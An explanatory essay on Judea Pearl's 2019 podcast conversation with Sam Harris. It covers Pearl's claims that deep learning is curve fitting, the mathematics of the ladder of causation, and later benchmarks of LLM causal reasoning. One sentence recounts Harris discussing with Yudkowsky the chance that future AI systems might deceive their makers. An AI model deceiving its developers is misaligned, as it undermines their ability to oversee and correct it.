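# Judea Pearl's 2019 conversation with Sam Harris on causation and AI (Making Sense, episode 164)

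## The 2019 conversation and what Pearl claimed

Judea Pearl is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who has spent most of his career on the mathematics of probability and causation. Sam Harris is an American author with degrees in philosophy and neuroscience who hosts the podcast *Making Sense*. On August 5, 2019, Harris released a conversation with Pearl as episode 164, *Cause & Effect*. The occasion was *The Book of Why*, which Pearl had published the year before with the mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie, but they also discussed artificial intelligence (AI). Pearl believed at the time that the method behind most recent progress in AI could not by itself lead to human-level intelligence. He also seems to have thought that human-level machines would be little cause for alarm, whereas Harris had long believed the opposite.

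### The two men

Pearl made his name in the 1980s, when AI researchers wanted programs that could stand in for a specialist, such as a doctor who looks at a set of symptoms and has to judge how likely malaria is. Probability theory supplies the answer in principle, at an impossible price. For thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient, the full table of probabilities has 2^30 entries, more than a billion. Pearl's way out was the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run into each variable from the few others that bear on it directly (its "parents"). The program then stores only the probability of each variable given its parents, and multiplies:

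P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

If no variable has more than three parents, thirty variables need at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers. Pearl described the gain in a May 2018 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, as a drop from exponential to polynomial computing time. (Strictly, that holds only for networks whose arrows do not tangle too much.)

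He won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest distinction in computer science, in large part for this work, though he had moved on from it long before. He told Quanta Magazine that he saw prediction and diagnosis as only the tip of human intelligence. He left colleagues to refine them while he looked for a way to compute with causes. He developed a theory of causal models, which are sets of assumptions about which things influence which, usually drawn as arrows, that can be used to calculate answers to causal questions.

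Harris came to AI through concern about its dangers. In February 2018 he recorded *AI: Racing Toward the Brink* with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on those dangers. They discussed the "alignment problem" (how to make an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people want), the chance that future systems might deceive their makers, and the race to build them. In March 2019 he spoke with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about threats to humanity's survival. *Nick Bostrom on Sam Harris podcast* reproduces the episode description, which lists topics ranging from nuclear deterrence to the simulation argument. Episode 153, which Edge described as nearly four hours long, featured the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the historian George Dyson. Pearl was a somewhat unusual guest because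 he was a founder of modern AI whose main complaint about the field was that it had taken a wrong turn.

### What is on record of the episode

Harris recorded the conversation in Pearl's office, as he recalled in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), a later episode with Pearl. The 2019 episode opens with Harris's remarks on the mass shootings in El Paso and Dayton, which had happened that weekend. The free version lasts about 50 minutes. The rest is for subscribers, according to the podcast's feed notes (Making Sense, 2019).

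Those notes list several subjects from the book: the failure of science to understand causation, the levels of causal inference, and counterfactuals (questions about what would have happened had something been different). The two men also talked about AI, consciousness, the illusion of free will, what knowledge rests on, and what it means for something to be possible. The notes do not give either man's position on any of this, and no full transcript appears to be openly available. The best evidence of what Pearl believed in August 2019 is therefore what he wrote and told interviewers over the preceding year and a half. He said a lot in that period, and what he said about deep learning was consistent.

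### *The Book of Why*

Every student of statistics learns that correlation is not causation, but statistics courses mostly leave out what causation is. In *Mind Over Data*, a talk at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, Mackenzie (2019) called them "strangely silent" on the point. He said this was because causation lies in the process that generates the data, not in the data itself, and a language for describing data alone has no words for it.

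Pearl's favorite illustrations are almost childish. A coming storm makes the barometer fall, and a falling barometer does not make the storm come, yet an equation linking the two reads equally well in either direction. Ordinary probability has the same defect:

P(storm) × P(barometer falls | storm) = P(barometer falls) × P(storm | barometer falls)

Both sides are the probability of seeing the two together, so the formula doesn't show that the storm is the cause. The difference between cause and effect appears only when somebody interferes. Pushing the needle down with your finger doesn't bring rain. Pearl represents this kind of interference with the "do" operator. P(storm | barometer falls) is high, but P(storm | do(barometer falls)) is no higher than the chance of a storm on any other day. He built what he calls the ladder of causation on this distinction, ranking questions by whether they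 concern seeing, doing or imagining.

Pearl liked to say that science had abandoned causal questions, though he told Quanta Magazine that his mother would have slapped him for saying it. It is less clear that the charge is fair to statisticians. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whose blog hosted a long argument over the book in January 2019, told Pearl that the two were "in agreement" that data analysis alone cannot solve causal problems and that substantive assumptions are also needed. Pearl's own blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, carries the exchange. So the principle was not radical by the time Harris and Pearl spoke. Pearl contributed a calculus for it, with rules for determining when data and assumptions together are enough to answer a causal question.

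*The Book of Why* is also written for people interested in AI, which is why it came up in the conversation. Mackenzie's website describes causal inference as essential to truly human-like machine intelligence, and says the aim is to give both scientists and machines the ability to ask and answer "Why?". *The Book of Why* proposes a "mini-Turing test" for this ability. Alan Turing's original test asked whether a computer could pass for a human in typed conversation. In Pearl's smaller version, the programmer encodes a simple story in any convenient form, and the test is whether the machine can then answer the causal questions about it that a person could.

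One objection is that a machine could cheat by looking up stored answers. The philosopher John Searle made a related point against Turing in 1980, when he argued that faking understanding is different from having it. Pearl and Mackenzie reply that there are too many possible questions to store an answer for each. A story with only ten yes-or-no variables already allows roughly 30 million questions of the form "how likely is this outcome, given that we see X and make Y happen?", and the number explodes as variables are added. The machine therefore needs a compact representation and a procedure for extracting answers from it, and a causal diagram was the only thing they knew of that met this need.

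The test is deliberately easy in one respect, because the programmer supplies the causal model and the machine does not have to find it. Pearl acknowledged that learning such models remained a major challenge, and he expected it to take a mixture of experiment, observation and human input. In 2018 he guessed that people would be programming models of reality into machines in perhaps ten years, and that machines would propose and revise their own models after that.

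### Deep learning, curve fitting and strong AI

Pearl criticized deep learning as curve fitting, meaning that it uses the same basic procedure as fitting a line to data. To fit a line y = a + bx to a scatter of points, you choose the a and b that make the total squared error in predicting y as small as possible. Deep learning replaces the line with a neural network, a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) instead of two. Training consists of showing the network examples, measuring its error, and slightly adjusting every parameter in the direction that reduces it. The fitted function might take in the pixels of a photograph and output the word "cat".

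Practitioners disliked the comparison to curve fitting. One common reply was that curve fitting seeks the closest fit to the data, whereas deep learning tries to avoid fitting its data too closely so that it will do well on new cases. Pearl answered in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that the objective makes no difference, because a system that optimizes some property of the observed data and refers to nothing outside them has only associations to work with, meaning facts about what tends to go with what.

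Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *AI Can't Reason Why*, an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, gave the example of a drugstore that hands its pricing to a program called Charlie. The store's records show no correlation between changes in the price of toothpaste and sales, because the human manager had changed prices only when competitors did. Charlie therefore recommends a higher price, and sales of toothpaste, floss and cookies fall.

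Some algebra (not in the essay) shows why Charlie could not get the answer from the records. Suppose sales equal s − k(p − c), where p is the store's price, c is the competitor's, and s and k are fixed. In the records p always equals c, so sales are always s. A flat curve fits them perfectly, and a million more rows of the same records would leave it flat. But if the store raises p by a dollar while c stays the same, sales drop by k. Even adding the competitor's price to the data would not help, since the two prices were always equal. Finding the answer would take an experiment or somebody's knowledge of how shoppers behave.

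In mid-2019 the achievements of deep learning were real but uneven. Programs beat people at Go, poker and picking faces out of a crowd, while self-driving cars using similar technology still ran into pedestrians and posts. Large language models (LLMs), deep learning systems trained mainly to predict text and the basis of today's chatbots and agents, were a research curiosity. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 that February, and it could write a plausible paragraph but tended to become incoherent over a page. Pearl was not alone in thinking that something was missing. A few months after the podcast, the machine learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf argued in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that the hard open problems of machine learning and AI are closely related to causality, and judged machine learning bad at thinking in the sense of acting in an imagined space.

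In these discussions, "strong AI" usually meant machines with general intelligence at or above the human level, which did not yet exist. Most people now call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pearl and Mackenzie had in mind machines that could converse with people and guide them, and they thought the public was badly mistaken to believe such machines were close.

### The two claims

Quanta Magazine quoted Pearl's best-known statement of the first claim in 2018: "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." When the interviewer suggested that he was not very impressed, Pearl replied that he was "very impressed", because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. His doubt was about what came next. He wanted to see a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and answer open scientific questions, and a machine that could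 hold a meaningful conversation and say that it should have done better. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews from Packt, he more bluntly called the field's concentration on deep learning "a hang-up".

The claim that curve fitting cannot reach human-level intelligence rests on three premises. The first is that passive observations alone do not determine the effects of actions, which Pearl called "a mathematical fact, not opinion" in the Quanta interview. The second is that deep learning systems have access only to passive observations. The third is that human-level intelligence requires answering questions about actions and about what might have been. A critic can accept the mathematics and still reject the conclusion by denying that a given system is limited in the way Pearl supposed.

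Pearl's wording allowed for that. *The Book of Why* says deep learning systems will never answer questions about interventions *as long as* they use only observational data and lack a causal model. In the newspaper essay, he and Mackenzie acknowledged that learning systems could already go beyond association in closed domains with inviolable rules, such as chess. Pearl wrote that learning machines worked "almost exclusively" in a statistical mode. Unlike the theorem, that description of the machines of January 2018 could go out of date.

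In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, Pearl presented causal reasoning as the eventual route to general intelligence, but not as sufficient on its own. Some critics thought even this too hopeful, as in the 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it*.

The second claim, that strong AI gives little cause for alarm, is much less well documented. According to the usual account, Pearl was relatively unworried in the 2019 conversation and Harris pressed him on it. That fits the tone of his 2018 interviews, in which he treated robots with free will, and even robots capable of evil, as an interesting software problem. But he seems to have published no sustained argument for the view at the time, nothing comparable to his case against curve fitting. When Harris raised alignment with Pearl in January 2026, he said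 he could not recall whether they had discussed it in 2019.

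## What the mathematics of the ladder of causation proves

Pearl told Quanta Magazine that the limits of passive observation were a mathematical fact. He was right, and in 2020, a year after the podcast, four researchers working in his tradition proved the point as a general theorem. It is less clear how much a theorem about data implies about AI, since Pearl's claim was about a kind of machine.

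### The three rungs

The lowest rung of Pearl's ladder is association, written P(y | x), the probability of y given that you see x. For example, a doctor might ask how likely a patient with a certain symptom is to have a disease. Counting how many past patients with the symptom had the disease is enough to answer this.

The middle rung is intervention, written with the "do" operator as P(y | do(x)). It covers questions such as "Will my headache go away if I take an aspirin?" Counting headaches among people who take aspirin won't answer this, because they were more likely than other people to have a headache to begin with.

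The top rung is the counterfactual. P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. For example, if you took an aspirin and your headache went away, a counterfactual question is whether it would have gone away without the aspirin. Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy* adds that randomized trials can estimate the effects of interventions, but counterfactuals require a model of the mechanism.

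A structural causal model defines all three expressions exactly. It consists of a rule for each variable, which computes that variable from its causes, and probabilities for the background factors that the model leaves unexplained. For an association, you run the rules unchanged and count the results. For do(x), you replace the rule for X with the constant x and run the model again with the other rules unchanged. For a counterfactual, you use the known facts to narrow down what the background factors were, then run the altered rules with those factors.

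### Why each rung needs more than the one below

With a complete model you can calculate the answer to any of these questions. The trouble starts when you have only the data. Suppose X is a fair coin, recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and Y always equals X. One possibility is that X causes Y:

X := coin, Y := X

Another is that a hidden coin sets them both:

X := hidden coin, Y := hidden coin

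Either way, half the records read (1, 1) and half read (0, 0). The two sets of probabilities are identical, so no statistic can separate the models, however many records you collect. Now force X to be 1. If X causes Y, then Y is certain to be 1. If the hidden coin sets both, Y is still a fair coin:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1 if X causes Y

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1/2 if a hidden coin sets both

The hidden coin is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. An experiment would quickly show whether the coin was responsible. If you set X to 1 ten times, the chance of Y coming up 1 every time would be only 1 in 1,024 under the hidden-coin model.

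Experiments also can't always distinguish between causal explanations. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a variation on an example of Pearl's. In a large hypothetical randomized trial, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients die. One explanation is that the treatment does nothing, and a hidden trait that half the patients have determines who survives. Another is that the treatment saves patients with the trait and kills those without it. Because half the patients have the trait, half of each group would die under either explanation.

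Take a treated patient who died. If the treatment does nothing, she would certainly have died without it. If it reverses fates, she would certainly have lived:

P(Y=1 had X been 0 | X=1, Y=0) = 0 if the treatment does nothing

P(Y=1 had X been 0 | X=1, Y=0) = 1 if it reverses fates

A court deciding whether the treatment killed her would need to know which is true. A bigger trial would not help, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. With different results, a trial can reveal more about an individual patient. If every treated patient had died and every untreated patient had lived, the trial would have shown that the treatment killed her.

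### How assumptions let you climb

Scientists often draw causal conclusions from records, sometimes rightly, by adding assumptions to the data. A well-known medical example shows how this works and what its drawbacks are.

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986), a study in the *British Medical Journal*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. It counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone, or smaller than 2 mm, after three months. Call open surgery treatment A, and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back, treatment B. B did better overall, but A did better with small stones and also with large ones:

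| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because 75% of the patients who had treatment A had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with 23% of those who had B. Stone size is a confounder, and the raw totals make A look worse relative to B than it is.

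To estimate what would happen if everybody had the same treatment, you can use the adjustment formula, in which z stands for stone size:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The ordinary success rate, P(y | x), is the same sum with P(z | x) in place of P(z). It weights each stone size by how common it was among the patients who got that treatment, whereas the adjustment formula weights it by how common it was among all 700 patients. Of these, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, so:

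A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% ≈ 83%

B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% ≈ 78%

After adjustment A leads by about as much as B led before.

The formula takes two steps to derive, and each rests on an assumption. You start from a sum that is true by the rules of probability:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

Then you replace P(z | do(x)) with P(z), on the assumption that choosing a treatment does not change the size of the stone. That is safe here, because the stone came first. You also replace P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z), on the assumption that among patients with stones of the same size, nothing else influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This is much harder to defend. If surgeons also tended to send frail patients to one of the treatments, the adjusted figures would be wrong too, and the table would give no sign of it. (You also need some patients of each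 kind on each treatment, but that you can check.)

You can't determine from the numbers alone whether to adjust. Suppose the columns recorded light and heavy bleeding during the operation instead of small and large stones, with every figure the same. Bleeding is partly a result of the treatment, so adjusting for it would remove some of the effect you wanted to measure. If nothing else confounded the comparison, the raw totals would be correct, and B rather than A would be the better treatment.

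Pearl's do-calculus generalizes this kind of derivation. It has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do", and a causal diagram determines when each rule applies. Researchers have proved it complete, meaning that if the diagram and the data are enough to determine an action's effect, some sequence of the rules will produce a formula for it. This is sometimes possible even with a hidden confounder, for instance when a treatment acts only through a measured intermediate step that the confounder does not directly affect.

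### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the coin and the trial are typical cases. Their causal hierarchy theorem applies to structural causal models with finitely many variables and no causal loops. For almost any such model, complete knowledge of one rung leaves some questions on the rung above unanswered, because another model matches the true one on everything at the lower rung but differs from it on the rung above.

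"Almost any" here means that the exceptions have measure zero in the space of all models. If you drew a model at random, using any smooth probability distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be exactly zero, just as a dart has no chance of landing exactly on a given line of zero width. Exceptions do exist. For example, if X is a fair coin and experiments show that Y always takes the same value as X, for everybody, they rule out hidden differences between individuals and so settle the counterfactuals too.

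The result has no exceptions between seeing and doing. For every model, the proof constructs another with the same observational data but different effects of action. Pearl's argument about deep learning relied mainly on this lower step. Exceptions are possible at the top of the ladder, and it is fair to object that they may not be rare there, because nature does not draw mechanisms at random. Even a device as common as a working light switch is close to being an exception.

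The theorem leaves room for causal inference from observational data, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that such inference is impossible. But the inference also requires assumptions that the data don't supply. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, cite a class of models in which observational data alone are enough to determine the whole causal structure. In these models every effect is linear, there are no hidden confounders, and the random noise does not follow a bell curve. It is difficult to know whether the world meets these conditions. Ibeling and Icard also proved that if an assumption is strong enough to license inference from experiments to counterfactuals in general, no statistical test could verify it.

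### From the theorem to AI

The theorem applies to anything that learns only by watching, whether it is a neural network, a human scientist or a computer of unlimited size. It therefore cannot show that people have an ability that networks lack. People learn about causes by acting, by being told, and by bringing assumptions to what they see. The theorem does not settle whether a deep learning system can do the same.

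A neural network can represent a causal model. In *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), Xia, Lee and colleagues built causal models that use a small neural network as each variable's rule. They proved that for any structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables, one of these neural models matches it exactly on all three rungs. They also proved that training the neural model to reproduce observational data almost never guarantees that it will match on the higher rungs. With the coin data, one network could learn "X causes Y" and another "a hidden coin sets both", and both would fit perfectly. But when Xia and colleagues built a causal diagram into the networks, they could train the networks to work out whether a given effect could be determined from the data and, if so, to estimate it.

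Pearl's warning matters in practice when the data really are passive. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a case in which patients choose between an AI doctor and a human one. Of those who choose the AI, 90% survive, against 80% of those who choose the human. A deep network trained on these records would predict very accurately how patients who choose for themselves will fare. But a health ministry that sent everybody to the AI because of these figures would make a bad mistake, because 89% would survive under that policy and 94% would survive if everybody saw the human. Even a randomized trial would miss the best policy, under which each patient gets the doctor they would not have chosen and 95% survive. To find that policy, the ministry would need to know how patients inclined toward one doctor would have fared with the other, which is a counterfactual question.

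However, deep learning is a way of adjusting parameters, and it works on data from any rung. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and learns from the results, on the rung of intervention. A program that learns a game by playing millions of moves is running experiments on that game. A language model learns only to predict words, but the words in a report of a clinical trial describe an intervention and its outcome, and Pearl conceded in 2023 that text gives such models causal information. So the theorem supports his first premise, that passive observation does not determine the effects of actions, but not his second, that deep learning systems have nothing else to learn from.

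### Do capable agents need causal models?

Pearl's third premise was that human-level intelligence requires the ability to answer questions about actions and about what might have been. For years this was plausible but unproven. Some programs adapted to many tasks without an explicit causal model, and other shortcuts might also have worked. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of the premise for agents that cope well with change.

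Their agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not alter the environment. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, or the agent would have nothing to adapt to. The demanding assumption is that the agent is robust to changes in the environment. Someone may fix any variable or shift its value, or choose at random among such changes. The agent is told what the change was but cannot retrain, and it must still do nearly as well as the best possible agent.

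Richens and Everitt showed that for almost all such tasks, an observer who knew an optimal agent's decisions under every change could reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's success. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction has an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall and may miss some weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

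A toy example, not taken from the paper, shows how an agent's decisions can reveal causal knowledge. An agent bets on whether a lamp with a faulty switch will be lit. You tell it that with probability r somebody will turn the switch on, and that otherwise somebody will smash the bulb. A good agent bets on "lit" only when r × P(lit | do(switch on)) is more than 1/2. You raise r gradually and find that the agent changes its bet at r = 0.625. Then P(lit | do(switch on)) must be 0.5/0.625, or 80%. You have worked out the effect of an intervention from the agent's bets, without the agent stating it. The real proof similarly finds the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's best decision changes.

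Richens and Everitt presented this as resolving the conjecture, which they attribute to Pearl, that human-level AI needs causal reasoning. That seems a little strong. No human is robust to every change in every variable, so human-level intelligence might require much less robustness than the theorems assume. Richens and Everitt expect less robust agents to have learned less complete models, which is reasonable, but the main theorems don't cover such agents. The result also stops at the middle rung. The model they recover predicts the effects of interventions, and as the trial example showed, that is not enough to determine counterfactuals.

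Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, moved from agents that cope with new environments to agents that pursue new goals, this time over many steps. The environment has finitely many states, its rules do not change, the agent sees the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other. For every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Then the agent's choices determine an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and the error of that estimate is at most

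√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 1/2 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), this gives an error of at most 0.1 with 51 sub-goals and 0.01 with 5,001. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues, since a competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve. This doesn't work for agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

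They also tried the method on trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

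The model in the 2025 theorem contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. It covers the effects of the agent's own actions, which is knowledge about doing. If two features of the world always change in the same step, the agent may not need to know which causes the other, though an agent that has to cope when somebody else interferes with one of them does. Richens and colleagues suggest that there may be a ladder for agents too, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. Their theorem shows only that an agent's choices encode a model, and leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan.

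Both theorems support Pearl's view that causal models are necessary, but not his pessimism about deep learning. They hold regardless of an agent's training or architecture, so an agent produced entirely by deep learning would have to contain a causal model if it was capable enough. Neither theorem guarantees that training will produce such an agent. As Richens and Everitt point out, if an agent's training data and built-in assumptions don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and so can't be robust. A network trained only on the coin records would fail as soon as somebody forced X to be 1, unless it happened to guess right. Only tests can show whether networks trained on games, experiments and most of the world's text do better.

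## What AI systems have since shown about curve fitting

Pearl tried out ChatGPT in 2023 with a puzzle from the first chapter of *The Book of Why*. A captain signals to a firing squad, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not fired? Most people see at once that he would not, because the second rifleman would have killed him anyway.

The puzzle is small enough to write out as a structural causal model, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

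rifleman 1 := signal

rifleman 2 := signal

death := 1 if either rifleman shoots

The prisoner is dead, so somebody shot him, which means the captain must have signaled. If we replace the first rule with "rifleman 1 := 0" and leave the signal at 1, rifleman 2 still shoots and the prisoner still dies. Somebody who only counted executions would wrongly predict that the prisoner lives, because in the records prisoners die whenever rifleman 1 shoots and live whenever he doesn't.

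### Pearl's test and his concession

Pearl described the test to his co-author in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023). ChatGPT first gave irrelevant replies, such as that it is dangerous to shoot people. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner could still have died, assuming that the second soldier had acted on the signal. Finally, it answered that the prisoner would be dead because the second soldier would have shot him, and that this was a case of "overdetermination", where more than one cause would have been enough on its own to produce the effect. Pearl graded this answer A+. He described the test again in 2024 to the podcast host Alex Molak, in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, and complained that he had to keep repeating assumptions that anyone could derive from the story. He called it an exercise in prompting.

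This was a weak test, because Pearl knew the answer and kept asking until he got it. The puzzle had also been in print for five years, so ChatGPT's training text may have included the solution. The hedge in the second answer was reasonable, though, since real soldiers sometimes don't shoot.

Even so, Pearl changed his mind about whether the ladder's restrictions apply to these systems. He told Mackenzie that the restrictions "do not hold anymore" because the systems learn from text, which can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. The theorem is still true, since it covers only passive observation. Pearl compared learning from such text to learning from teachers who had learned from books.

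Pearl had reservations about ChatGPT, which he said had no causal model of its own into which it could fit new knowledge. If you asked it about inoculations, in a problem with the same structure as the firing squad, he said you would have to start prompting from scratch. He put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder. A program that learns chess by playing does learn what its moves lead to, but in Pearl's view it can infer nothing about a move it hasn't tried, or about the result of combining two actions it has only tried separately. Combinations are difficult because two drugs can each be safe alone but lethal together. But chess is an odd example of the problem with untried moves, because after a couple of dozen moves nearly every position is new, and a strong program has to judge moves it has never made there.

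### Are they causal parrots?

Pearl's remark about inoculations is a prediction that can be tested, but only with problems that a model can't have read about. Many early tests lacked such problems. In 2023, for example, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues asked LLMs about real-world causes and effects. The same year, Matej Zečević and colleagues suggested that LLMs were "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts from their training text without being able to reason about causes.

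Zhijing Jin and colleagues designed the CLadder benchmark (2023) to tell the difference. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2025) describes it as a set of 10,112 yes-or-no questions from all three rungs, each with an answer computed from a causal model. Some of the stories are realistic, some contradict common sense, and some use invented words ("zory affects gwet"). In one question, talent and hard work both affect admission to elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. Does talent affect hard work in this group? The right answer is no. An admitted student with little talent probably got in by working hard, so the two are negatively correlated among admitted students even if neither affects the other.

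Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 62.0% in 2023, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), and 70.4% when Jin and colleagues' prompt led it through the steps of a causal analysis. Reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering, came later. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 81.4% of newly generated CLadder questions right when it answered directly and 94.7% when it reasoned first. On the original CLadder questions, it did about equally well on those that contradict common sense and those with invented words, so it can't have been reciting causal facts.

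It might still have been exploiting quirks of the test, which has been public since 2023. Clarke and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation. They found that the answer is always "no" when a question like the one about talent asks whether one thing affects the other, whatever the numbers. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical model made of many decision trees, on surface features such as a question's length, its wording and a few of its probabilities, and it scored 87%. When they deleted the causal diagram and background conditions from the questions, five leading LLMs lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without the probabilities needed for the answer, the LLMs scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

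This is a serious criticism of the benchmark. As an explanation of how the best LLMs do so well on it, it fits badly with Clarke and colleagues' own results by type of question (both LLMs reasoned before answering):

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the one about talent | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Average effect of an action | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
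| Counterfactuals without any randomness | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the questions with the easiest shortcut. Both LLMs did well on the counterfactual questions without randomness, which are the closest to the firing squad example, while the random forest did no better than chance on them. Perhaps the LLMs had learned subtler shortcuts. Training on 16,000 CLadder questions raised the accuracy of four small models from between 52% and 64% to above 94%, but it is hard to say what they learned.

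The deleted diagrams may also matter less than they seem to. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated causal questions at random. In 73.5% of those about the average effect of an action, they found that the effect equaled the observed difference between cases with and without the action. If many CLadder questions are like this, an LLM can answer them correctly without the diagram.

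The evidence from other written tests is messy. *CounterBench* (2025) has 1,200 counterfactual questions with nonsense names, and most LLMs did little better than guessing when it came out. Clarke and colleagues got the same result in 2026 even for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, but they gave the commercial models what they call a one-word prompt. The open model Olmo 3.1 32B scored 50.4% in their tests and 68.3% in tests by Dai and colleagues, who also consider the questions ambiguous. Because one model's score can differ by 18 points between two laboratories, the benchmark provides little evidence about causal reasoning.

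Dai and colleagues' own test covers 18 types of question, most of which require calculating a probability rather than answering yes or no. GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, averaged 46.1%. The small open model Qwen3-8B got 35.4% right when the causal model was written in symbols, but only 16.1% when the same kind of problem was written in computer code. This is the same failure to transfer that Pearl complained of. After training on 66,603 worked examples, Qwen3-8B's average over all the questions rose from 25.1% to 53.0%. Its average on seven causal benchmarks outside its training also rose, from 59.6% to 68.7%. So ordinary training on text, which Pearl would call curve fitting, produced causal skills that partly carried over to new kinds of problem.

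AI systems still do worse on open-ended questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested how well models trace the long-run consequences of hypothetical changes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but every model was far from perfect, and the models did better in science and engineering than in other fields.

### Experiments in invented worlds

These puzzles all supply all or most of the causal model, as Pearl's mini-Turing test does. Finding the model is a different skill, and people mostly do it by experiment. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind and colleagues studied whether a network could learn from passive data how to experiment, including from descriptions of other people's experiments. Molak told Pearl that it could in simple cases. Pearl replied that such a system copies the causal models of the people who wrote the text, and called the mixture "a salad of rumors".

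If LLMs have learned only a jumble of other people's claims, that should be little help in a world that nobody has written about. Several groups have since tested LLMs in such worlds. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, used an imaginary machine and four objects, some of which are "nexioms". Depending on the rule, the machine turns on either when any nexiom is placed on it or only when all of them are. The player places objects on the machine, watches what happens, and decides when to stop. Each of the four objects may or may not be a nexiom, and either rule may apply, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possibilities.

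GPT-5 found both the nexioms and the rule in all 24 runs under the easier rule and in 22 of 24 under the harder one. Among adults, 48 of 51 succeeded under the easier rule and 34 of 51 under the harder one. Under the harder rule, successful adults used about 11 tests and GPT-5 used about 10. Samiei and colleagues stress that GPT-5 fell short of the top human players, but they chose those players because they had made no mistakes. A better reason for caution is that GPT-5's 24 runs were six puzzles, each run four times. Weaker models did much worse, and one solved the harder version only once.

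*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on a new causal model in every episode. The agent studies measurements of imaginary crystals and may intervene by changing some of their properties. It then has to predict the frequency of another crystal that obeys the same equations and state which variables affect which. With six variables and observations alone, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal diagrams scored only 0.47 on a scale where 1 means every arrow is right and none is missing. When it could also intervene, its diagram score rose to 0.80 while its prediction accuracy fell to 80%.

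This result illustrates Pearl's point about curve fitting well. Good predictions went with a poor grasp of the causes, and it took interventions to improve the diagram. But an LLM made those interventions. Its weaknesses also resembled human ones. Yang and colleagues found that agents tended to stop too early, with about half their experiments unused, and that failed runs ended with theories that contradicted the agents' own data. In the four-variable version, making the agent check its theory against the data raised accuracy from 48% to 60%.

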